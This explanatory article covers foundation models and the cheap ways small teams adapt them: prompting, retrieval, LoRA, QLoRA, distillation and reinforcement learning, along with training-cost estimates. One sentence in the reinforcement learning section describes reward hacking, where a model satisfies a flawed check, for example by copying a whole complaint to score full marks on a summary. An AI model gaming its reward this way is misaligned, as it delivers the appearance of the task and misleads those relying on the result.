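# Foundation models and the spread of deep learning to actors without large training resources

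## What is a foundation model, and what did building a language system take before?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that one organisation trains once, at great expense, on a large and varied body of data, and that many others then adapt to their own tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before foundation models, developers had to train a separate model for each language task, more or less from scratch.

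In 2015, a small firm that wanted to sort customer complaints into categories such as billing, delivery and faulty goods needed someone to read thousands of complaints and label each one by hand. An engineer then trained a classifier on the labels, which could do only that task. If a new kind of complaint appeared, someone had to start labelling again. Today the same firm can write a sentence describing each category and send these descriptions, along with the complaint, to a language model that another company trained. The model replies with the category.

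*Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes how a team at Google made this change in a project, begun late in 2022, to sort the comments that people type into product surveys. The first system used one yes-or-no classifier per category. The team had designed it to be easy to set up, but few colleagues adopted it, because labelling enough comments to train a classifier took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand. If research teams inside Google could not spare the labour, a small firm had little chance of doing so. The second system gives Google's Gemini model a name and a plain-English description for each category, with no extra training.

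Maddock and colleagues report that an untuned language model tends to be less accurate than a classifier trained for the task, though the gap varies, and that it may sort the same comment differently on different runs. To measure how often the model is wrong, a team still has to label a test set by hand. However, *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites research in which some language models classified complaints well with no task-specific training, and better when the prompt included a few relevant examples.

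### Weights, tokens and pretraining

Language models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, a number called its weight. To train a network, a program runs examples through it, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned, so copying the model only requires copying the weights and some fairly standard software.

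A language model takes in text as tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google model, had a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. In its most common form, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The program adjusts the weights to lower the penalty and repeats the process through billions of tokens. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. Training sets could grow so large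 because plain text is plentiful, while labelled text is scarce and costs money.

The argument for first training a complaint classifier to predict the next word is that good predictions depend on information the classifier also needs. Consider "The parcel came three weeks late, nobody answered the phone, and I am absolutely". A model that rates "furious" well above "delighted" must have weights that register the tone of the whole sentence, and tone is a large part of what a complaint classifier needs. Howard and Ruder (2018) argued more generally in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that predicting words draws on sentence structure, links between distant words and sentiment, all of which other language tasks also need. Using what a model has learned on one task for another is called transfer learning.

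### From ULMFiT to GPT-3

Transfer, the reuse of a trained network for a new task, was already routine for images. Developers took a network that had learned to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and trained it a little further on their own pictures. Most good text systems used pretrained word vectors, lists of numbers that stand for words, and the complaint-sorting firm of 2015 could have used them too. But word vectors fill only the first layer of a network, and the layers above it still had to be trained from scratch. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le did fine-tune a whole language model in 2015, meaning that they continued its training on data for a particular task. According to Howard and Ruder, Dai and Le's method needed millions of documents from the same field to perform well.

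For their method, ULMFiT, Howard and Ruder pretrained a model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued the training on text from the target task, and added a small classifier on top. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. The paper's headline claim is that it matched one trained on a hundred times as many, but that version also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, which a small firm may not have. Pretraining helped most where data were scarce. It cut the error rate from 10.67% to 5.69% on a set of about 5,500 questions to sort by type, but only from 5.52% to 5.38% on 120,000 news articles. Howard and Ruder noted that businesses mostly have small and medium-sized datasets. Pretraining is also the expensive stage, and it has to be done only once.

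*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed that October. The model trained on about thirty times as much text, 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and learned by filling in hidden tokens from the words on both sides rather than by predicting the next token. The larger of its two versions had 340 million weights. To turn it into a classifier, a developer added one output layer and trained the whole network briefly on labelled examples. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks, and anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce the results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU (Google's specialised hardware) or in a few hours on a graphics processor.

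Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning still usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task for strong results. Their alternative was GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. OpenAI pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). A user steered GPT-3 by writing a prompt containing an instruction, perhaps some worked examples (typically 10 to 100), and the new case. The model answered by continuing the text, without any change to its weights.

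This is called in-context learning. Prompting is zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction, one-shot when it includes one example, and few-shot when it includes several. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's accuracy at 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, which equalled or beat any fine-tuned model working without reference documents. GPT-3 came in slightly behind the best fine-tuned models on many other tests, and it struggled with some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Later models beat those scores long ago, but people still use in-context learning, as the complaint-sorting firm does.

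### Open weights and API access

BERT and GPT-3 also reached their users by different routes, and the field is still divided between the two. Google published BERT's weights, making it an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, explains that weights capture what a model has learned, so publishing them lets other people reuse, modify or adapt the model. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own computers and gave a limited group of people access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The customer's text goes to the owner's machines, which send back an answer.

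Someone who holds the weights can run the model offline, retrain it, and keep it after its developer has moved on. An API customer needs no costly hardware, but the owner decides what the service costs, how it changes and when it ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, says that open weights particularly benefit people with few resources, but warns that nobody can recall them after release. The developer of an open-weight model can still keep its training data secret. Both open-weight and API-only models can serve as base models. A base model is any pretrained model that others build on, whether or not its developer has also trained it to follow instructions.

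### The Stanford report

The name "foundation model" dates from August 2021, when more than 100 researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They define a foundation model as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, meaning tasks that come after pretraining. Their examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't specify how broad the data must be, so it describes a role more than a technology. They acknowledge that the techniques had existed for decades.

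Some researchers objected to the name "foundation model". Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, called it misleading because builders can rely on a foundation, whereas these models failed erratically. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, objected to any suggestion that language models with no grounding in the physical world could underpin all of AI research. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, replied that the word describes what the models are for, not how good they are, and agreed that the existing ones were shaky.

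Two ideas organise the report. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training and not from anyone's explicit design. Homogenization means that more and more applications come to rest on the same methods, and eventually on the same model. Bommasani and colleagues trace both through three periods:

| Period | What emerges from training | What applications come to share |
|---|---|---|
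| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features of the data that matter for the task | The design of the network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Abilities such as in-context learning | The trained model itself |

The report's main example of emergence is in-context learning, which it describes as an ability that nobody specifically trained for or expected. Calling it unexpected is a stretch, because Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test a hunch that the ability, faint in the much smaller GPT-2, would grow with size. Still, nobody wrote it in by hand. Nobody writes in a model's faults either, which makes them hard to foresee, and homogenization then spreads each fault to many systems.

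According to the report's abstract, a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". For example, a complaint classifier and a tool for screening job applications start with the same weights if both are built from BERT. Brief fine-tuning may well leave in place a fault that nobody was looking for, and prompting doesn't change the weights at all. Bommasani and colleagues compare this to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many makes of car. One of their examples is other researchers' argument that BERT has an Anglocentric sense of which things are similar, which could do harm if people applied it in settings where it doesn't fit.

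The paper repeats in its introduction the flat claim that adapted models inherit their foundation model's defects, but elsewhere it says only that AI systems "might" inherit the biases of a few foundation models, and it calls for research on how far common training data lead to uniform failures in adapted models. It also allows that a developer can suppress a bad behaviour during adaptation, or put a filter between an abusive model and the public. On this reading, inheritance is a tendency with a plausible mechanism, and its strength has to be measured. A better base model can also benefit everything that people build on it.

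The report adds that "homogenization is not inevitable", but it is referring only to developers who deliberately widen the range of perspectives in their training data, and to models that answer in the manner of different personas. Either might make one model's output more varied, but neither would add another model to choose from. *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022) distinguishes sameness that comes from having few models, few datasets or few organisations, and broader data do not increase the number of organisations. Bommasani and Liang addressed that larger problem in their reply to critics. They also called the current trajectory "not inevitable", and wanted wider access to the models and less control over them by big technology companies.

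Even in 2021, training a foundation model was too expensive for the vast majority of AI researchers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an existing model can take as little as a paragraph of plain English. Many more people can therefore build a language system than could in 2015, but they rely on far fewer underlying models.

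## How does a small team turn an existing model into its own system?

Adapting a base model means fitting it to a task, with anything from a single prompt to weeks of further training. A firm that sorts complaints by describing its categories in a prompt has adapted a model. A team usually does best to start with methods that don't change the model's weights, because they need little data and work through an API. Training becomes worthwhile when better prompts stop helping, or when long prompts cost too much to send with every request.

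### Prompting and retrieval

For few-shot prompting, the firm might put twenty old complaints, each with its category, before the new one in the prompt. It can test a new prompt within minutes. But the model retains nothing from the examples between requests, so it has to process them again every time. Twenty examples of 100 tokens each add 2,000 tokens to a request, or 20 million tokens over 10,000 complaints. Prompts also have a maximum length, so a firm with thousands of labelled complaints can't fit most of them in. Small changes in the wording or order of the examples can also change the answers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *LoRA* that fine-tuning GPT-3 gave significantly better results than few-shot prompting.

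Retrieval deals with a different problem, which is that the model's training data didn't include the firm's refund policy. The team splits its documents into short passages and runs each one through an embedding model, a small network that turns text into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a customer asks whether a faulty kettle can go back after 40 days, the program converts the question the same way and finds the passages whose lists point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's list q and a passage's list p, q·p / (|q||p|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 at right angles. The program pastes the best few passages into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them.

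Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the firm can update the policy by replacing a file. An ordinary server can run the search. Many failures start with that search. If it returns last year's policy, the model will probably answer from it. Retrieval is also bad at questions about a whole collection, such as how many complaints there were about one courier in a year, because the few passages it returns won't contain the total. Pasting in documents gives the model facts but does little to give it a skill it lacks.

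### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model. Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the team wants. As in pretraining, the training program penalizes errors in predicting the next token, but usually only for tokens in the answer.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, ran most of their experiments on 5,000 examples for each of four real customers' tasks. They work at Baseten, a company that trains and hosts models for others. A model drafted each answer, an automatic evaluator graded it and explained its errors, and the model revised it until it passed. Building the evaluator took weeks of work with each customer's experts. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the penalty on unseen text by about 20% for one task and 8% for another. Training on the same 5,000 examples more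 than about twice made the penalty worse.

The bigger obstacle is hardware. To run a model with 8 billion weights, a computer needs about 16 GB of memory, at 2 bytes per weight. To train the model with Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each weight), it needs 16 bytes per weight, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks down as follows:

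- 2 bytes for the weight itself.
- 2 bytes for its gradient, a number that measures how the penalty would change if the weight did.
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, because rounding to 2 bytes would wipe out many small adjustments.
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of past gradients and one of their squares.

Fully fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights takes 128 GB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, not counting the intermediate results for the examples being processed. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB. The 16-byte figure comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which used GPT-2 as its example. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights filled only 3 GB, but the standard software of the time couldn't train it on a 32 GB chip. Chips now have more memory, and Marques, Cesar and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency*,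 fully fine-tune models of about GPT-2's size on a single cloud processor. Storing the values used in training at lower precision also saves memory. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a figure of at least 60 GB for full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model, about 9 bytes per weight.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. O'Neill and colleagues used the IFEval test to measure whether their models obeyed explicit instructions, such as a word limit. An untuned 8-billion-weight model scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on a customer-support task, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.73 with two passes through the data and 0.34 with eight. This drop matters to a firm that expects to change its instructions after the system goes live. Training on any one customer's task also lowered the average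 score on each of the other three.

### Low-rank adapters

A fully fine-tuned model is also as large as the original, so a team with many tasks has to store a full-size model for each one. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft calculated that a hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 TB. They proposed low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

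Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, where ΔW is a table of changes the same size as W. Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes a typical task needs have a simple structure, and that the product of two thin matrices could stand in for them:

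W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The team chooses a small value for r, the rank. When the layer runs, A reduces the k input numbers to r numbers, and B turns those into d outputs.

A low rank limits the changes that BA can represent. With r = 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. If B is (1, 2) and A is (3, 1), BA is a table with the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Every row must be a multiple of A, so BA cannot produce most two-by-two tables. At higher ranks, BA is a sum of r such tables, which allows more varied changes.

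A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights each, which leaves 131,072 to train, 128 times fewer. For any d by d matrix at rank r, the reduction factor is d/(2r), so doubling the rank halves it.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model until the first adjustment. If both matrices started at zero, neither could change, because the gradient of each is a product that includes the other. Programs multiply BA by a constant divided by r, which keeps the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about the same at different ranks.

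After training, the team can either add BA to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as before, or keep the adapter as a separate file and swap adapters on one copy of the base model. With GPT-3, LoRA shrank the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Training memory fell by much less, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, because the base weights still have to be in memory.

### When adapters match full fine-tuning

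Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, but later researchers disagreed about whether that holds in general. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, is the best-known attempt to settle the question. The company, which sells LoRA training, tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a range of learning rates for each. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning when the adapters covered all the layers and the dataset was small enough for the adapters to hold. Hu and colleagues had put adapters only on the attention matrices, which relate the words of a text to one another, and that worked noticeably less well in the company's tests.

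Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter on all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million weights, so by these rough figures it should have room for about 88 million tokens. The 5,000 answers in O'Neill and colleagues' largest task came to about 15 million tokens, while pretraining uses tens of trillions.

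In 72 matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, full fine-tuning always reached a penalty at least as low as LoRA's, but LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. On the customers' own evaluations, LoRA did as well or better.

Both companies have a commercial interest in fine-tuning, so less favourable results deserve some weight. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects several. Across more than 100 tasks on T5, an older Google model, LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning. Another team used the same procedure for both methods, repeated each run 10 to 20 times, and found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. That is a real gap, but a firm sorting complaints may well accept it because LoRA needs a fraction of the memory.

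LoRA saves less computation than memory. For an N by N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass gradients back to earlier layers, and N² to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last step and adds 6Nr for an adapter of rank r. With N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results with free software, gives the same figure. On O'Neill and colleagues' machines, though, the two methods took almost the same time per step.

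Beginners are more likely to go wrong with the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and O'Neill and colleagues found that it was about 33 times, so a rate reused from full fine-tuning will be far too low for the adapter. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that, of 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for nine of these versions and for plain LoRA, all ten performed within 1–2% of one another, so a small team loses little by using plain LoRA.

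A small team's time is probably better spent on its training data than on choosing an adapter's rank. In the classification experiments of *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026), a rank-16 adapter trained on examples with balanced coverage beat a rank-64 adapter trained on examples with poorer coverage.

The evidence is mixed on whether LoRA protects the base model's general abilities. The University of Virginia's module says it does because the base weights don't change, but the adapter still alters the model's output whenever it is in use. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found that both methods lowered IFEval scores by similar amounts. A team can still restore the original model by removing the adapter.

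### Quantization and QLoRA

With LoRA, the base weights of an 8-billion-weight model still take up 16 GB. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits. Suppose a block of weights contains 0.02, 0.06 and −0.10. The program divides each by the largest absolute value in the block, 0.10, multiplies by 7 and rounds, which gives 1, 4 and −7. Whole numbers from −7 to 7 fit in 4 bits. To use the weights, the program divides by 7 and multiplies by 0.10, which gives 0.014, 0.057 and −0.10. One unusually large weight makes the others in its block less precise, so programs use small blocks, often of 64 weights, to limit how many are affected.

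Many teams use quantization just to run a model on cheaper hardware. Training quantized weights directly is much harder, since a small adjustment usually disappears in the rounding. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the 4-bit weights fixed and training 16-bit LoRA adapters on top of them. For each calculation, the program expands the weights it needs to 16 bits and passes the gradients through them to the adapters. The method also places the 16 values that 4 bits allow closer together near zero, where most weights are. Quantizing the scaling constants as well saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-weight model.

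QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune LLaMA 65B from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional graphics card. LLaMA 65B was one of the largest models the public could download at the time. Dettmers and colleagues found no loss of quality compared with 16-bit fine-tuning, provided the adapters covered every layer.

The same sums for an 8-billion-weight model, with a rank-16 adapter on every layer, come out like this:

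| Memory needed | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 16 GB | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Gradients, precise copies and averages for the base weights | 112 GB | none | none |
| Adapter, with its own gradients, copies and averages | none | 0.7 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Total before working memory | 128 GB | 16.7 GB | 4.7 GB |

A 4-bit model takes up somewhat more than half a byte per weight, because the scaling constants need room and some parts of the model usually stay at higher precision. Dettmers and colleagues measured about 5 GB for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with the 3.5 GB that half a byte per weight would give. Working memory grows with the length of the examples. For short examples, Dettmers and colleagues cut one large part of this memory from 567 MB to 18 MB by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. A gaming card with 12 or 16 GB should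 be enough if the examples are short.

The rounding causes problems at lower precision. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) chose the adapter's starting values to cancel some of the rounding error, which helped most at 2 bits. Merging a 16-bit adapter into 4-bit weights produces a 16-bit model again, and according to *QA-LoRA* (2023), quantizing that model a second time can greatly reduce accuracy, especially at few bits. A team that wants to keep the memory saving can leave the adapter separate.

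### Distillation

A team with few training examples can use a stronger model to produce more. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The complaint-sorting firm could have a large, expensive model label 50,000 old complaints, fine-tune a small model on those labels, and run it on its own server. Training changes the student's weights, through LoRA or full fine-tuning, but the team only needs to be able to query the teacher. O'Neill and colleagues' loop of drafting and grading is also distillation when the drafts come from a model other than the one being trained.

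Each example carries more information if the team can see the teacher's probabilities. Say the teacher gives a complaint about a smashed parcel a 70% chance of belonging under delivery, 25% under faulty goods and 5% under billing. A plain label keeps only "delivery", and the student never finds out that the case was a close one. With the probabilities, the training program can minimise

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

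where p(v) is the teacher's probability for a token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the team has only the teacher's text, the token that the teacher chose counts as 1 and all the others as 0, and the formula turns into the ordinary next-token penalty. Owners of closed models reveal few of these probabilities or none, so distillation from an API normally means training on text. Some owners' terms of use also restrict it.

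Large developers also train on other models' outputs. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab used data from open models in the last phase of training its model, Inkling. One of those open models was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The student also learns the teacher's mistakes, since the penalty treats them the same as everything else. And because it trains only on text the teacher wrote, when it makes its own mistake partway through a long answer, it has to continue from a point unlike anything in its training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead, and the teacher scores every token. In self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from MIT, the teacher is a copy of the same model with an expert's answer in its prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that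 Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at using software tools rose from 42.9% to 63.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 70.6% with self-distillation.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model on tasks for which nobody has written good answers but a program can tell a good answer from a bad one. The model attempts a task several times, and the program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a database query, and two return the right result. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Subtracting the average leaves +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less so.

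Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model learns about one bit from each attempt, however long the attempt is. The company's experiment with maths problems used about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, and it did as well as full fine-tuning in the experiment.

So the adapter can be tiny, but the model had to generate 320,000 answers, which takes a lot of computing for the amount learned. The team needs a supply of tasks, a reliable way to check the answers, and either the model's weights or a service that trains them for it. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* describes one such service, which offers reinforcement learning on open-weight models in Amazon's cloud.

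If all attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task. If the check is badly designed, the model may learn to satisfy it without doing the job. For example, if the reward for summarising a complaint counts how many of the key facts appear, a model can get full marks by copying out the whole complaint.

The gains can be large when the check is sound. Thinking Machines Lab reports that one customer trained the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.1 to forecast real events. On 100 questions with known outcomes, the model's error was about 34% lower than before training and 22% lower than that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vendors publish their best cases, and this one covers a single narrow task.

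### Hosted fine-tuning

Even with LoRA, large models need many chips working together, and adapting training code to run on them takes highly specialised skills (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hosted services take over that work. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, for selected users in October 2025 and opened it to everyone that December.

A user of Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and sends the service four kinds of request: to compute the gradients for a batch of examples, update the weights, generate text from the model, and save progress. The service splits the calculations across its chips, schedules them and recovers from hardware failures. According to the company's documentation, *Tinker*, users can switch base models by changing a single piece of text in the program, and they can download the weights they have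 trained.

By October 2026, Tinker offered models with 4 billion to 1 trillion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning of the largest would take 16 TB, the combined memory of 200 H100s. Tinker offers only LoRA, which lets many customers' training runs share the same machines and keeps the cost down.

The user still has to supply the data, choose the penalty or reward, and judge whether the result is good. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that good results depend on getting many details right, so it publishes a collection of worked recipes.

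AI models can now do some of this work too. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company in which the model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model by itself. It wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its own errors. This took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the original's.

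### What adaptation cannot do cheaply

Giving a model broad new knowledge, or abilities far beyond those it already has, takes substantial resources with any of these methods. Pretraining uses roughly a million times as much text as O'Neill and colleagues' largest task. Adapters in particular have limited capacity. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that when researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on large amounts of new text, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Rank 256 did match full fine-tuning on ordinary instruction examples. Describing the changes that full fine-tuning made to the weights took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

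Full fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. But a hospital that wants a model to master a speciality its pretraining data barely covered would need a large body of text on the subject and enough memory to train every weight, and would be doing much of the original developer's work. If the hospital mainly needs the model to quote current guidelines correctly, retrieval requires far fewer resources.

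Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. If the model never succeeds at a task, a team can start with easier tasks or first fine-tune it on worked examples until some attempts succeed. Long training across many tasks may build a skill gradually, but that is no longer a small project. Distillation can transfer abilities from a stronger model to a small one, though the small model's capacity limits what it can learn.

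When a model lacks an ability, it is often cheaper to switch to a better base model than to keep training the old one. On all four of O'Neill and colleagues' tasks, larger models reached a lower penalty after the same fine-tuning. Newer models can also be quicker to adapt. In an investment-analysis task that Thinking Machines Lab built from public earnings calls, Inkling 2 Small needed 75 steps of reinforcement learning to reach the level its predecessor reached in 200, and it ended at a higher level.

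## What does it cost to train a base model, and what does it cost to adapt one?

A fine-tuning run on an existing model can cost less than $100 in computing, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars for training a leading base model. Someone still has to prepare the data and check the results, and their wages can easily exceed the computing cost.

### Frontier training runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the wear on purchased chips and the price of electricity, gives the same total. But both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements, so the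 match doesn't make that number more certain.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% each year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the growth in cost.

Other measures give slower growth. In an earlier study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that costs had risen by a factor of 2.4 a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive known run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4 to December 2026 gives about $1.3 billion at twofold growth and $2.9 billion at 3.5-fold growth. Outsiders can't easily check either figure. According to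 Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models.

A strong model doesn't always need a record budget. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

All these figures cover only the final run that produces the released model. Before that run, a developer also pays for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, the estimated share was 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai), based on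 documents from their stock market listings. That comes to about $32 million and $27 million for roughly a year's models at each company. The error bars are wide, and a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's figure.

Developers also pay research staff, which Epoch AI put at 29–49% of the development cost of the models it examined in detail. Total computing bills are larger still, because they include serving customers. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 bill at $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

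### Small models and adaptations

Anyone can estimate the cost of a smaller run with the formula that Denain and Wu used:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved) × price per unit of time

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because each of the three multiplications described in the previous section comes with an addition. A model with 1 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens, therefore needs 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps a quarter of that in practice. At that lower speed, the run would take 2,000 chip-hours and cost $4,000 at $2 an hour.

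The same calculation for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, gives 7 million chip-hours. Alpha One Index's *AI Model Training Cost Index* reports 6.4 million, so the formula works reasonably well. But the $4,000 model would have trained on one-fiftieth as much text as Llama 3, which anyone can download for free. Training a small model from scratch makes sense mainly for research, or for data that existing models handle badly.

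Adaptation costs less again, at least in computing:

| Project | Computing cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek V3 from scratch | $5.5 million | Earlier experiments, wages |
| Training Llama 3 70B from scratch | $7.7 million | Earlier experiments, wages |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B with QLoRA on 1 million examples | $3,500 | Collecting and checking the examples |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 70B with QLoRA on 50,000 examples | $196 | Collecting and checking the examples |
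| Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with QLoRA on 50,000 examples | $10 | Collecting and checking the examples |

These estimates come from Alpha One Index and are inconsistent with one another. The $3,500 run uses four H100s for three days, or 288 chip-hours, which implies about $12 per chip-hour. The figure for training Llama 3 70B implies $1.20 an hour for the same chip. At the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4, fine-tuning on a million examples would cost under $600. The error is small compared with the cost of a frontier run, but it could matter to a small firm's budget.

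A better-documented case is Thinking Machines Lab's $426 demonstration from 2026, described in the previous section. But it was a vendor's showcase, and a customer would still have had to decide what to build and whether the result was good enough.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, note that exact fine-tuning costs are hard to obtain, and that they include the wages of in-house staff and of outsourced workers who label data. O'Neill and colleagues spent weeks on each automatic evaluator alone. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, two weeks of work costs nearly $6,000, more than any fine-tuning run in the table.

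### Sharing the cost

Suppose that F is the cost of training a base model, N is the number of products that share it, and a is the cost of adapting it for one product. Then

cost per product = F/N + a

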